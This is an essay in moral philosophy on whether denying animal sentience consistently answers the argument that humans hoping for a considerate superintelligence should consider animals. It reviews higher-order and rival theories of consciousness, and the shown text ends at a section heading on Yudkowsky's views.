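# Denying Animal Sentience as a Consistent Reply to Reciprocity Arguments about AI

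## The reciprocity argument and the reply that animals do not feel

Many people who think about the long-term future of AI expect systems far more capable than humans, and hope those systems will treat humans well. Humans already have that kind of power over animals, and they use much of it to farm and eat them. According to the reciprocity argument, anyone who wants a more powerful AI to weigh human interests should, by the same principle, weigh the interests of animals.

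One reply, "the denial" for short, is that the two situations differ because most animals have no experience that matters morally. On this view, burning a human's hand hurts someone, but burning an animal's paw only sets off a reflex and some avoidance behavior. The denial has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, followers of Descartes who cut open live animals justified their belief that the animals felt nothing by citing his claim that animals lack reason and a soul.

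The rule behind the reciprocity argument goes back at least to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who advised in his letter *On Master and Slave*, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He expected the retort "But I have no master", and answered that his reader was young and might yet have one. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, renames the rule "recurprocity" and applies it to superintelligent AI. A being can hope for roughly the same treatment from a superior species that it gives to inferior ones. Van Belle regards this as a special case of the Golden Rule, and thinks an AI might adopt it because the AI may one day face a more capable successor.

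### What the argument claims

The reciprocity argument is easy to confuse with a forecast. In *Homo Deus*, according to a review in Prospect (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that a new super-species may treat humans as humans treat domesticated animals. *veganism is necessary*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, describes how this could happen. The concern is that an AI will inherit the values of whoever controls its construction, and that people who see little wrong in tormenting powerless animals will pass on that indifference to powerless beings in general, including humans.

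One commenter on the post objected to such forecasts, arguing that nobody knows which beings an AI would think matter, so it might just as well condemn humans for the many video game characters they have killed. Others have asked why an AI would judge humans by how they treat animals rather than by how they treat beings who can do mathematics. And if engineers can control an AI's values well enough to make it care about suffering, they can presumably make it care about humans directly, even if humans eat animals.

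These are good objections to the forecast. They do not touch the moral argument, which concerns what humans can consistently ask for, however the AI turns out. Suppose an AI runs a factory and could save a little energy by leaving a pipe hot enough to burn any hand that touches it. The moral argument then goes like this:

1. The AI ought to count a worker's burned hand as a cost, even if the workers can neither resist the AI nor repay it.
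2. The reason is that the burn hurts someone. The AI's greater power and intelligence do not cancel that reason.
3. Where two cases do not differ in any morally relevant respect, the same obligation holds in both.
4. Animals in human hands are such a case. They are weaker and less intelligent than humans, and burning them hurts someone too.
5. So humans ought to count the burns of animals as a cost.

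The conclusion is only that the animal's burn has some weight, which leaves open how much. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) goes further and defends equal consideration, the principle that interests of similar kind and strength count equally no matter whose they are, though differences in capacities can still justify differences in treatment. Van Belle, by contrast, lists a "gradualist" principle, which grants fewer privileges and resources to species with lower levels of sentience, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could well hold it. A gradualist can accept all five steps of the argument and still give the animal's pain less weight.

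The denial has to reduce animals' moral weight to zero, not just lower it, and it does so in the second half of step 4. Someone who denies that animals feel can still agree that the AI owes the workers something, why it does, and that like cases call for like treatment. They disagree about whether burning an animal hurts anyone.

### An early exchange on LessWrong

Several of these positions appeared in an early LessWrong discussion about whether advertising vegetarianism is a good use of charitable money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, had remarked that he chose his meals for health and productivity and would happily pay to offset the meat. The philosopher David Pearce asked whether the institute wasn't hoping for exactly this from a superintelligence, friendliness toward less intelligent creatures. Later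 in the discussion, a commenter called SaidAchmiz compared killing animals to breaking up ore-bearing rocks, an act that needs no moral justification. Pearce found it ironic that people who feared what a vastly superior intelligence might do to humans would dismiss the plight of animals in human hands.

Another commenter saw no irony, because someone who cares only about human-level beings can consistently worry about what an AI does to humans without caring about animals. The commenter allowed that the best design for a safe AI might involve perspective-taking that also leads it to care about animals, but thought this would be a fact about the world that implies nothing about what anyone ought to value.

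SaidAchmiz gave a different answer. He was not sure that most animals have experiences at all, and experience did not seem to him central to moral worth.

These answers affect the argument differently. "I care only about humans" expresses a preference. It is consistent, because a person can want one thing and not another without contradiction. But it leaves the argument at step 1, where the speaker wants the AI to spare the worker's hand but does not claim that it ought to. An AI that cared only about other AIs would be just as consistent, and the speaker could object only that they dislike the result. Some people will accept this, since they plan to build an AI with the right preferences and do not expect to have to persuade one. The reciprocity argument gives them no reason to change their position.

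The claim that animals lack the relevant property describes a difference that a judge who was neither human nor animal could investigate and come to accept. One sign that a speaker is describing a difference, and not just justifying a preference, is a willingness to apply the same standard to humans. SaidAchmiz showed this willingness when he said in the same discussion that very young children do not have the moral worth of cognitively developed humans, which few people would say merely to win an argument about eating meat.

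His second doubt, however, weakens the denial as a reply. If something other than experience is central to moral worth, then animals' lack of experience does not settle whether they matter morally. The denial needs only his first doubt and the ordinary view that experience matters a great deal.

### A relevant difference is enough

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) state the consistency requirement in step 3 for a different purpose. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, they argue that some possible AIs would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Their first premise is that if one entity deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, a relevant difference between them must ground the difference in status. They argue that rejecting this premise makes ethics implausibly arbitrary. They draw from it a "Difference Test", which holds that anyone who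 ranks one kind of being above another should be able to point to the difference that justifies the ranking, and that a person who cannot is open to suspicion of bias.

The principle applies unchanged to animals, and Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a weaker version of their argument that replaces humans with mammals. The principle requires a relevant difference between beings to justify any difference in treatment, but it does not specify which beings are alike. So a person can accept it fully, give great weight to human burns and none to animal burns, and still be consistent, provided that humans and animals really do differ in a relevant way.

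Schwitzgebel and Garza leave room for several accounts of which differences are relevant to moral status. On a broadly Kantian view the relevant properties are rational capacities, and on a broadly utilitarian view they are capacities for pleasure and pain. They themselves propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so a being's body or internal architecture matters only through its effect on those. Conscious experience is a psychological property in their sense, so someone who denies that animals feel is citing a kind of difference that their proposal permits.

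Schwitzgebel and Garza's mention of social properties might seem to allow the preference for humans after all, on the ground that humans are related to their own kind and so owe them more. They consider an extreme version, drawn from Hobbes, on which species owe one another nothing until some contract binds them. They point out that such a Hobbesian might also say that space aliens who killed humans for their own benefit would do nothing wrong. The view also weakens a human's appeal for mercy from an AI, since the factory AI and the worker are not kin either.

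The difference also has to connect with the reason in step 2. spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), a review attacking Harari's book, argues that human life is more precious than a pig's because of human consciousness and the ability to think abstractly and imagine ends before acting, not because might makes right. This is a real difference, not just a preference. But a pig's inability to think abstractly does not show that a burn doesn't hurt it, since a creature might be unable to plan and still be in agony. The reviewer seems to accept this, and adds that human superiority does not justify cruelty to animals.

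Intelligence is also an awkward choice because the AI will have more of it. Vox's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* cites the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn's observation that people respond to this threat by treating emotion and the ability to feel as the mark of true consciousness, even though they share those qualities with animals. Someone who wants to protect humans but exclude animals therefore needs a property that animals lack and that does not simply track intelligence. The claim that experience depends on self-reflection supplies one. That convenience is a reason to check the claim closely, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

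### What happens when a hand burns

To check it, one has to separate several things that the word "feel" runs together. Return to the worker who touches the hot pipe.

Nerve endings in her skin respond to the heat, her arm jerks back, and her brain registers damage at the fingertips. This is a first-order state, meaning a mental state about the world or the body. If she can also use the information to reason, speak and act deliberately, such as by deciding to run the hand under cold water and warn a colleague, then she has what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Block believes many animals have it too, since it does not require speech.

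Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be in it, as there is to have a burned hand. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The worker's pain feels bad, while seeing her reddened skin is also an experience but need not feel good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "sentience" more broadly, for phenomenal consciousness in general, so two people who agree that a fish is sentient may still disagree about whether it can feel pain.

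The worker can also be aware that she is in pain. This awareness is a higher-order state, a mental state about another of her own mental states, and it need not be a sentence in her head. A self-model, which is a mind's internal representation of itself and its workings, may underlie it. The worker's self-model represents her as someone who has sensations and whose attention has just been drawn to the pain.

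Finally, the worker is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The pipe is not, so if the burn damages its coating, that matters only to whoever needs the pipe. An owner who keeps his dog away from the heat purely because the dog was expensive treats the dog like the pipe.

If the dog puts its paw on the same pipe, it yelps, pulls back, licks the paw and avoids the pipe from then on. Both sides can accept this, and can also accept that the dog has a first-order state that registers the injury, and even that it has access consciousness. They dispute whether there is something it is like for the dog, and whether that something is bad.

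### The four premises

The denial in its full form rests on four claims.

- **The theory premise.** Experience requires reflection on one's own mental states. Without a higher-order state of the right kind, the registering of a burn goes on with no felt pain.
- **The animal premise.** Most animals lack this capacity for reflection. The dog registers the burn, but does not represent itself as being in that state.
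- **The moral premise.** A being without such experience has no moral claim of its own. If nothing hurts the dog, nobody wrongs the dog by burning it.
- **The human premise.** Humans meet the criterion, and would still meet it if an AI applied it. The worker reflects on her pain in whatever way experience requires, and a far more capable mind would have to agree.

The theory premise and the animal premise together imply that most animals have no experience. With the moral premise, they imply that most animals have no moral claim. Step 4 of the reciprocity argument then fails, and step 5 no longer follows. The human premise keeps the criterion from excluding the worker, but it does not establish her claim on the AI. That claim comes from step 2, the principle that a burn counts because it hurts someone. A person who denies animal sentience and their opponent both accept this principle.

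These claims are consistent with one another and with steps 1 to 3, because there is a possible world in which all of them are true. In that world, felt pain arises only where a mind represents its own states, humans do this and dogs do not, and only felt experience gives a being a moral claim. The AI then owes the worker a cooler pipe, and the worker owes the dog nothing for the dog's own sake. This description may be false of the actual world, but it contains no contradiction. Pearce's charge of irony, taken as a charge of inconsistency, therefore fails against anyone who holds all four premises.

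The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that research on whether animals attribute mental states to themselves or others has concentrated on chimpanzees and, to a lesser extent, the other great apes. Someone who claims only that "most" animals do not feel could fully concede the case for chimpanzees and still consistently deny that dogs, pigs and chickens feel. Most of the practical consequences of the denial concern animals like these.

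The remaining question is whether the premises are true, and the consequences differ depending on which one is false. If the theory premise is false, the dog may be in pain without any reflection. If the animal premise is false, the dog may pass the test meant to exclude it. If the moral premise is false, the dog may have a claim even though it feels nothing. Any of these would reopen the case for the animal. If the human premise is false, the dog gains nothing, and the worker loses the protection that the person who hoped for a considerate AI wanted.

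The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers commonly think experiments can investigate self-consciousness in animals, whereas phenomenal consciousness is much more contested. The animal premise is therefore the more testable of the two claims about minds, while the theory premise depends heavily on philosophical argument. The encyclopedia describes the idea that phenomenal consciousness depends on rational, self-reflective thought as a strong and highly doubted claim that still has defenders. Yudkowsky, who holds that experience requires a reflective self-model, accepts something like it. The most developed support for the idea comes from higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state.

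## Higher-order theories of consciousness and which animals they exclude

Higher-order theories are attempts to explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not. They start from cases in which people perceive something without being aware that they do. The best-known is blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field. But David Rosenthal's *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* (2025) reports that when experimenters press them to guess what is there, they typically guess right more than 80% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, people with blindsight can even catch a ball thrown from their blind side. The entry also describes D.F., a patient with damage to a different part of the visual system. She does no better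 than chance at saying which way a slot is turned, yet she can post a letter through it almost normally.

Everyday life may offer milder examples. In *Brute Experience* (1989), the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a driver, deep in thought, who steers around a double-parked truck but is not aware of having seen it. Rosenthal regards such cases as mere inattention, so blindsight is the stronger evidence.

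The denial is about pain, though, and there is less evidence for unfelt pain than for blindsight. Carruthers knew of no actual equivalent of blindsight for pain. He describes a soldier who burns his hand on a red-hot gun barrel in battle, jerks it away and feels nothing, but he concedes that this might be a mere reflex. So he imagines a patient, Mary, who never feels pain in her legs but behaves as though she does. When someone jabs her feet, she grimaces and groans but sincerely says that she feels nothing. If she twists an ankle, she asks for something to stop her grinding her teeth, not for a painkiller.

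Carruthers argued that anatomy makes a patient like Mary possible. Human pain travels along two nerve pathways, a fast one that gives its location and precise feel, and a slower, older one that produces the desire for it to stop. Some types of morphine suppress the slow pathway, and patients then say that the pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. Mary would instead want the pain to stop without feeling it, which Carruthers thought only surgery could bring about. Unconscious pain is therefore a thought experiment in his paper, unlike unconscious vision, which had been observed. He still concluded that dogs and pigs are in Mary's position and that their pain deserves no sympathy, though he later withdrew the moral conclusion.

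### From awareness to higher-order states

Higher-order theorists hold that a conscious mental state is one that its subject is in some way aware of being in, which philosophers call the Transitivity Principle. On this view, a person with blindsight does not consciously see an X shown on her blind side, because her brain registers it but she is not aware of seeing it.

If the factory worker who touches the hot pipe were wholly unaware of being in pain, it would be odd to call her pain conscious. So a conscious pain requires that she be aware of it, and to be aware of something, she has to represent it somehow, as she represents the pipe when she sees it. Her conscious pain therefore involves both a first-order state that registers the burn and a higher-order state that represents her as being in pain, and without the higher-order state she would be like Mary.

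Higher-order theorists add that the awareness has to be direct. If a psychiatrist convinces a man that he wants to kill his boss, the man has learned of his desire by inference, and it may still not feel like anything to him.

First-order theorists such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye reject the principle, even though it sounds almost like a definition. They hold that a perception is conscious when it makes its subject aware of the world or the body and is available to shape beliefs and decisions. On their view, the worker's pain makes her aware of her hand, and she does not also have to be aware of the pain. They can explain blindsight too, because information from the blind side does not reach belief and planning in the normal way.

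Carruthers once thought he had an answer to this. *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* (Carruthers 2005) starts from evidence that humans have two visual systems, one that guides movements as they happen and one that supports recognition and planning. Both produce detailed representations of the world, but people are conscious only of those from the planning system. Carruthers asked why being available for planning should give a representation a subjective feel, and argued that only a higher-order theory could explain it. A first-order theorist can ask the same about availability for higher-order thought, and higher-order theorists have had trouble answering.

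A simpler objection is that the principle leads to an infinite regress. If the worker's pain is conscious because she has a thought about it, it seems that this thought must also be conscious, which would require a further thought, and so on. The standard reply is that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. It becomes conscious only when she has another thought about it, as happens in introspection, when she examines her pain.

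This reply works, but it changes what the theory premise can mean. The word "reflection" in that premise suggests introspection, while higher-order theories require only an unconscious representation, which the worker could have while cursing the pipe and paying no attention to her own mind. If so, evidence that dogs never introspect would not show that they feel nothing. Denying that dogs are sentient requires the stronger claim that they lack even unconscious higher-order states, and how plausible that is depends on how sophisticated such states have to be.

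### One burn under five theories

Rosenthal's theory applies the principle most directly. The burn puts the worker in a first-order state of pain, and she then has the thought that she is in pain. This thought must actually occur, and it must not seem to her to rest on inference. Rosenthal starts from speech. When the worker says "my hand hurts", her words express a thought that makes her aware of the pain, and she would have that thought even if she said nothing. So his theory requires her to be able to think about herself and her sensations in some way, but it does not require language.

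One worry about higher-order theories is that they may require too many thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of many details at once, which would take either a separate thought about each detail or a few immensely complex thoughts. A defender can reply that the richness is partly an illusion, since people often fail to notice sizeable changes in a scene in front of them. The problem is less serious for simpler experiences, such as the pain of a single burn.

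Inner-sense theories replace the higher-order thought with something more like perception. John Locke proposed an early version in 1690, and David Armstrong and William Lycan defended modern ones. On this view, the worker's brain monitors her pain in roughly the way her eyes monitor the factory floor. She needs no concept of pain or of herself, just as she needs no concept of a wavelength to see red. But nobody has found an organ of inner sense. Carruthers also objected that a device able to represent experiences in full detail would have to be almost as complex as the visual system, and that there is no good explanation of why it evolved. Lycan has since given up the theory. He now thinks that some kind of attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and he sees little reason to regard attention as a higher-order representation.

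Carruthers argued in 2000, and again in 2005, that a pain is conscious because it is available to a mental faculty that could form thoughts about it, even if no such thought occurs. His theory therefore doesn't require a higher-order thought for every conscious experience, but it is puzzling how mere availability could affect how anything feels.

His answer is that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the mind can do with it. For example, some blind people have used a device that turns video camera images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they feel only tickling, but after they practice moving the camera themselves, they begin to experience objects at a distance, such as a ball coming toward them. The stimulation on the skin is the same, but their minds have learned to use it differently. Carruthers argued that pains similarly acquire a second content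 once a mind can think about experiences as experiences. The worker's pain then represents both damage to her hand and an experience of pain.

Rosenthal has objected that a mere disposition to have a thought does not make anyone aware of anything. A possible reply is that people know many things they have never thought about, such as Daniel Dennett's example that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Whether or not this reply succeeds, Carruthers's theory is demanding, because it requires a faculty that understands experiences as experiences. His 1989 version was stricter. An experience was conscious only if it was available to conscious thinking, and that thinking also had to be available for further thought.

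The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls requires even more, holding that phenomenal consciousness depends on thoughts about other thoughts, both with a language-like structure. The worker meets this condition because she can combine representations according to rules, as words combine in a sentence, and can think about the result. A dog that monitored its pain in some simpler way would not meet it.

The neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown connect higher-order states to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. On their account, sensory areas register the worker's burn, but she consciously feels it only with the help of prefrontal activity. Brown also holds that the higher-order state alone determines what an experience is like. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, calls models of this kind "non-relational" because they do not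 explain consciousness as a relation between two states. LeDoux and Brown have extended the account to emotions such as fear.

### How simple can the higher-order state be?

All five theories imply that the worker feels her burn, but they differ on whether the dog that steps on the same pipe has the right sort of higher-order state.

In 1989 Carruthers assumed that no one would seriously claim that dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs or chickens consciously think things to themselves, and he had serious doubts even about the higher primates. By 2005 he made his conclusion depend on whether chimpanzees could have thoughts about mental states, which researchers still disputed. If chimpanzees could not, he argued, then probably no animals besides humans are phenomenally conscious. But he added that he had no stake in the answer, and that if chimpanzees or dolphins turned out to have such thoughts,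 they would be conscious too.

Rocco Gennaro, another higher-order theorist, thinks the required thoughts are much simpler. In *Consciousness*, Gennaro (2018) argues that higher-order thought theory is compatible with consciousness in most animals. He and Carruthers co-wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on higher-order theories and recently revised it (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026), so their opposite verdicts on animals do not come from unfamiliarity with each other's arguments.

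They disagree partly about the word "I". If the dog has to think "I am in pain", it needs some concept of itself, and some philosophers have argued that this must be a concept of a single subject that has many experiences and persists through time. Gennaro replies that a much cruder concept would do, such as "this particular body". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, the philosopher Robert Lurz goes further and holds that the dog needs no concept of itself at all. People can think "it is raining" without thinking of any thing that rains, and perhaps a dog can think "it hurts" in the same way.

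Gennaro once suggested that an animal without the concept of an experience of green might still have a simpler concept of seeing green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if this concept amounts to "there is something green where those eyes are pointing", it is about eyes and objects, not a mental state. If the concept really is about a mental state, it is less clear that most animals have it. The concept of pain is hard to simplify for the same reason. A dog surely has some way of representing that its paw is damaged, but this is a first-order state. To be in conscious pain on these theories, the dog must also represent that the paw hurts.

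Robert Van Gulick's solution is to let the higher-order representation be implicit in how a state interacts with the rest of the mind. But if implicit representation requires so little, any animal that drinks implicitly represents its own thirst, and every mental state in every creature may count as conscious. To explain blindsight, a higher-order theory needs a requirement strict enough to leave some mental states unconscious.

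Rosenthal argues that animals need higher-order thoughts to learn connections between their senses. An infant, for example, has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Neither vision nor hearing alone can represent this connection, so the infant must have a simple thought that one type of sensation goes with another. This thought is about the infant's own sensations, so it is a higher-order thought. Many animals have to learn similar connections, and Rosenthal concludes that very many of them have conscious sensations.

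The weak point is the claim that the infant's thought is about its sensations. The infant could instead be thinking about its mother, that the person who looks like this also sounds like that. Rosenthal replies that an infant or an animal has access to things in the world only through the sensations they cause. This is true, but it does not follow that the infant thinks about the sensations, just as people read the news through their glasses without thinking about the glasses. Rosenthal's reasoning would also seem to make ordinary perceptual beliefs higher-order thoughts. So his theory allows for conscious pain in dogs, but this argument does not show that they have it.

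Rosenthal also distinguishes animals' sensations from their thoughts. He thinks children become aware of their own thoughts by learning to talk about them. They first notice that they are disposed to say something, then learn to describe themselves as thinking it, and eventually do so automatically. He sees no other likely way to acquire higher-order thoughts about thoughts. On his view, a dog's pain may well be conscious while its belief that its owner is at the door is not. This distinction would not support the denial of animal sentience, which requires that the dog's pain not be conscious either.

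The table summarizes how the verdicts follow from the requirements.

| Theory | What a conscious pain requires | Animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Actual higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | A thought that one is in pain, usually unconscious, with no need for language | Very many, for sensations but not for thoughts |
| Actual higher-order thought (Gennaro) | Such a thought, with very simple concepts of self and experience | Most |
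| Inner sense (Armstrong, formerly Lycan) | An internal monitor, with no concepts | Possibly many, if they have the monitor |
| Reflexive thinking (Carruthers, 1989) | Availability to conscious thoughts that one can think about in turn | None, or at most some higher primates |
| Dispositional (Carruthers, 2000) | Availability to a faculty for thinking about experiences | Probably none if chimpanzees lack the faculty |
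| Language-like higher-order thought (Rolls) | Thoughts about thoughts, both with a language-like structure | Perhaps none |
| Prefrontal versions (Lau, LeDoux, Brown) | Higher-order states that depend on prefrontal cortex | Few, if simple sensations need prefrontal activity |

The last row is especially uncertain because researchers mean different things when they say consciousness involves the prefrontal cortex, and Gennaro thinks the relevant higher-order states may lie elsewhere in the brain.

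So a person cannot defend the denial of animal sentience just by citing higher-order theories as a group. They need one of the demanding versions, and a reason to prefer it that does not assume animals feel nothing.

### Dennett's doubts and Rosenthal's answer

Dennett is the best-known recent philosopher to doubt that animals have any conscious states. In a 1995 article on animal consciousness, he argued that researchers should first build a theory of human consciousness and only then check which parts of it apply to which animals. Rosenthal defends this method because behavior that looks conscious may not be.

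He illustrates this with Helen, a rhesus macaque in a Cambridge laboratory in the 1960s. Surgeons removed her primary visual cortex, whose loss eliminates conscious vision in humans. After adjusting, Helen could find her way around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in midair. If her vision was unconscious, as Rosenthal infers from the human cases, then even fluent and complicated behavior does not show that an animal is having an experience.

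Dennett then applied his own theory, and Rosenthal disagrees with him here. In Dennett's view, the brain processes many competing "drafts" of what is going on, and a draft becomes conscious only by having the right kind of effects, chiefly on what the person can report. Animals cannot report anything. Researchers can train them to press buttons instead, but because the training uses rewards, a button press might be a conditioned response to an unconscious state. Dennett concluded that animals are probably never in conscious mental states. He also doubted that a creature without language could have thoughts about its own mental states, so he did not expect Rosenthal's theory to give a different answer.

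Rosenthal replies that Dennett confuses consciousness with the evidence for it. A report is good evidence that a person is aware of a state, but most conscious states go unreported. Consciousness depends on the awareness, and a creature might have that awareness without being able to express it. On whether animals can have the necessary thoughts, Rosenthal cites research suggesting that great apes and some monkeys monitor their own cognition, which he considers harder than having a simple higher-order thought.

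Rosenthal also thinks that experimenters can get around the problem of conditioning by testing for unconscious perception. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied three macaques with blindsight in the right half of their visual field. The monkeys had to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials they could instead touch an area that meant "nothing appeared". When the stimulus was on the blind side, they chose this option whenever they could, but when it was unavailable they often touched the correct place. Human patients with blindsight do much the same when they deny seeing anything and then guess correctly. When the stimulus was on the normal side, the monkeys never chose "nothing appeared". Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously.

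The experiment is good evidence that monkeys have something like human blindsight, but weaker evidence that they see consciously on the normal side. Rosenthal notes that unconscious perceptions are typically weaker signals than conscious ones. A monkey with no conscious vision might therefore report "nothing" when a signal is weak and touch the right place when it is strong. To rule this out, experimenters would need to match the strength of the signals on the two sides and see whether the monkeys still responded differently. Even then, the result would concern only sight in monkeys, and extending it to pain in pigs or chickens would take a further argument.

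### Objections to the theories themselves

What higher-order theories imply about animals matters only if one of the theories is true, and critics have raised several objections unrelated to animals. One concerns higher-order states that have no target. If the worker's thought that she is in pain is separate from the pain, she could presumably have the thought without the pain, and it is unclear whether she would then feel anything.

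Rosenthal says she would, and gives a real example. Some dental patients report pain during drilling even though the tooth has no living nerves. Apparently fear, noise and vibration lead them to think they are in pain. After the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Rosenthal concludes that the higher-order thought is enough for conscious pain. But the example does not rule out two other explanations. The patients' fear may have produced a real first-order pain, much as a placebo can reduce one, or they may have vividly imagined a pain.

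Ned Block extends the objection to pain. Pain is awful, he argues, and it would be remarkable if merely having an unconscious thought that one is in pain were awful in the same way. If the awfulness comes from the first-order state, the thought alone cannot be enough for a pain that matters to anyone. Gennaro avoids the problem by requiring both states, so a higher-order thought without a first-order state produces no experience. Brown accepts the opposite consequence, that the higher-order state alone determines the experience.

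A higher-order theorist who denies that dogs feel pain has to say which state makes pain bad. If it is the higher-order state alone, the theorist must explain how a thought can be agonizing. If it is the first-order state, dogs may well have it, and the theorist must explain why it feels like nothing until the dog has a thought about it.

A more basic objection is that higher-order theories don't explain how representing a mental state could make it felt. Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about an unfelt pain make it hurt? Lycan replies that only mental states can be conscious, and a rock is not a mental state. This is correct but does not explain much. Van Gulick and Gennaro add that a pain, unlike a rock, can become part of a larger mental state that includes awareness of the pain.

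Rosenthal notes that learning new concepts can change experience, as when a person who has taken a wine-tasting course tastes things they never noticed before. He argues that if new higher-order concepts can alter an experience, then higher-order thoughts plausibly give experiences their feel in the first place. But concepts like "oaky" describe the wine, not the taster's experience of it, so the example seems to show only that first-order concepts affect perception.

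Higher-order theorists can also reply that their critics ask too much of a theory. People can easily imagine a creature that has all the right higher-order states and no experience, but they may just as easily imagine one that satisfies any other scientific theory of consciousness and feels nothing. Higher-order theorists can then argue that a theory succeeds if there is good reason to think that conscious states are identical to the states it describes, whatever people can imagine. This defense is reasonable, but first-order theorists can use it equally well, so it does not support the extra requirement of higher-order states, which excludes the dog.

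Many people find it so obvious that dogs feel pain that they reject as false any theory that implies otherwise. Carruthers tried to explain this conviction away. He argued that when people wonder what a dog's pain is like, they imagine it "from the inside", and they imagine a conscious pain because they don't know how to imagine an unconscious one. So they would find it natural to attribute conscious pain to dogs whether or not dogs had any.

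He gave a similar response to the argument that conscious experience is needed to explain what animals do. A shopper picks out a ripe tomato because she sees that it is red, and a monkey picks out a ripe fruit for the same reason. The shopper's experience is conscious, but on a higher-order theory that fact does not help explain her choice, so the monkey's choice is no evidence that its experience is conscious. Both responses weaken the case for animal consciousness, but they give no positive reason to think that animals lack it, since people would imagine a dog's pain as conscious whether or not it was.

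### Rival theories and Carruthers's change of mind

The leading rival theories drop the higher-order requirement and generally include more animals. First-order theorists argue that many creatures, from fish to bees to chimpanzees, form beliefs based on their perceptions and sensations, and that these perceptions and sensations are therefore conscious. According to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and report. Many animals have brains with a broadly similar organization. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, feedback within sensory areas can be enough for consciousness, so a large prefrontal cortex would not be necessary. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system forms an integrated whole, which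 would probably make consciousness very common among animals.

Carruthers, one of the leading advocates of the view that higher-order theories exclude animals, has since adopted global workspace theory. Simon explains why in *Human and Animal Minds*, a review of Carruthers's 2019 book of the same name. Carruthers thinks a theory of consciousness has to satisfy four conditions. It has to allow for experiences more fine-grained than people's concepts, for widespread unconscious perception, and for every human mental state being either conscious or not, with nothing in between. It also has to explain why consciousness seems so mysterious, such as why people can imagine "zombies" that are physically just like humans but have no experience. He used to think global workspace theory failed one of these conditions. He now thinks both it and his old theory satisfy all four, and he prefers global workspace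 theory because it is simpler.

In The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), Carruthers argues that even under the new theory, there is no answer to which animals are conscious. In humans, there is a sharp threshold between perceptions the brain broadcasts and those it doesn't. Other species have systems that resemble the human workspace to varying degrees and in different respects. One animal might have good long-term memory but little ability to plan, and another the reverse. But Carruthers thinks it makes no sense to call an animal's pain partly conscious, since there either is something it is like to have it or there isn't. Consciousness would therefore have to begin at some degree of similarity, and nothing in the way people use the concept determines what that degree is.

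Carruthers (2017) argues in *The problem of animal consciousness* that further research could not settle the boundary between conscious and non-conscious animals, because it would be "[s]tipulated, not discovered." He asks his audience to suppose that scientists know everything about how the mind of a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee works. If they then call the chicken conscious, they have put it in a category without discovering anything new about it.

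Carruthers has a second argument, which Simon illustrates with a goldfish. Suppose a person attends to one of her own experiences and asks whether the goldfish has states like *this*. Carruthers suggests she is asking what the goldfish would judge if it could apply her concept of experience to its own states. But to apply that concept, the goldfish would need a workspace and a human-like ability to think about its own mind. A goldfish with those abilities would correctly judge that it was conscious, but we would learn nothing from this about the actual goldfish, which lacks them.

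Several philosophers have rejected Carruthers's conclusion. Simon suggests that a word can refer to a natural category even when people's use of the word does not pick out that category precisely. "Conscious" might refer, for instance, to having attention-like networks that give a mind a center around which it coordinates its activities. Carruthers admits that this would make many animals determinately conscious, but he denies that the concept of consciousness works this way. If Simon is right, there is a fact about which animals are conscious, though people may not know it. Jonathan Birch argues in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* that future science is unlikely to show that there are no facts about consciousness to discover beyond healthy adult humans. *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020) contends that Carruthers's argument proves too much,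 because it would also imply that there are no facts about human consciousness. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls Carruthers's position "nihilism".

Carruthers's current view does not support the factual claim that animals are not sentient, whether he or Simon is right. If Carruthers is right, there is no fact about whether a dog is in pain or feels nothing. If Simon is right, there is a fact, and the natural categories that "conscious" might refer to include many animals. Someone who wants to say that dogs, pigs and chickens are definitely not sentient could still return to the theory Carruthers held in 2000, since his change of mind does not refute it. But they would have to say what that theory explains that the simpler one does not.

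## Yudkowsky's view that experience requires a reflective self-model

Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion about farm animals is close to the one Carruthers reached in 1989. Carruthers began with cases in which people seem to perceive things without being aware of them, whereas Yudkowsky began by asking what happens in a brain to make its owner say "I have experiences". He has stated his view mostly in social media posts and online debates, so readers have had to piece much of it together.

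The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) that he had heard lots of people say they weren't vegan because of Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness.

### What Yudkowsky has said about pigs and chickens

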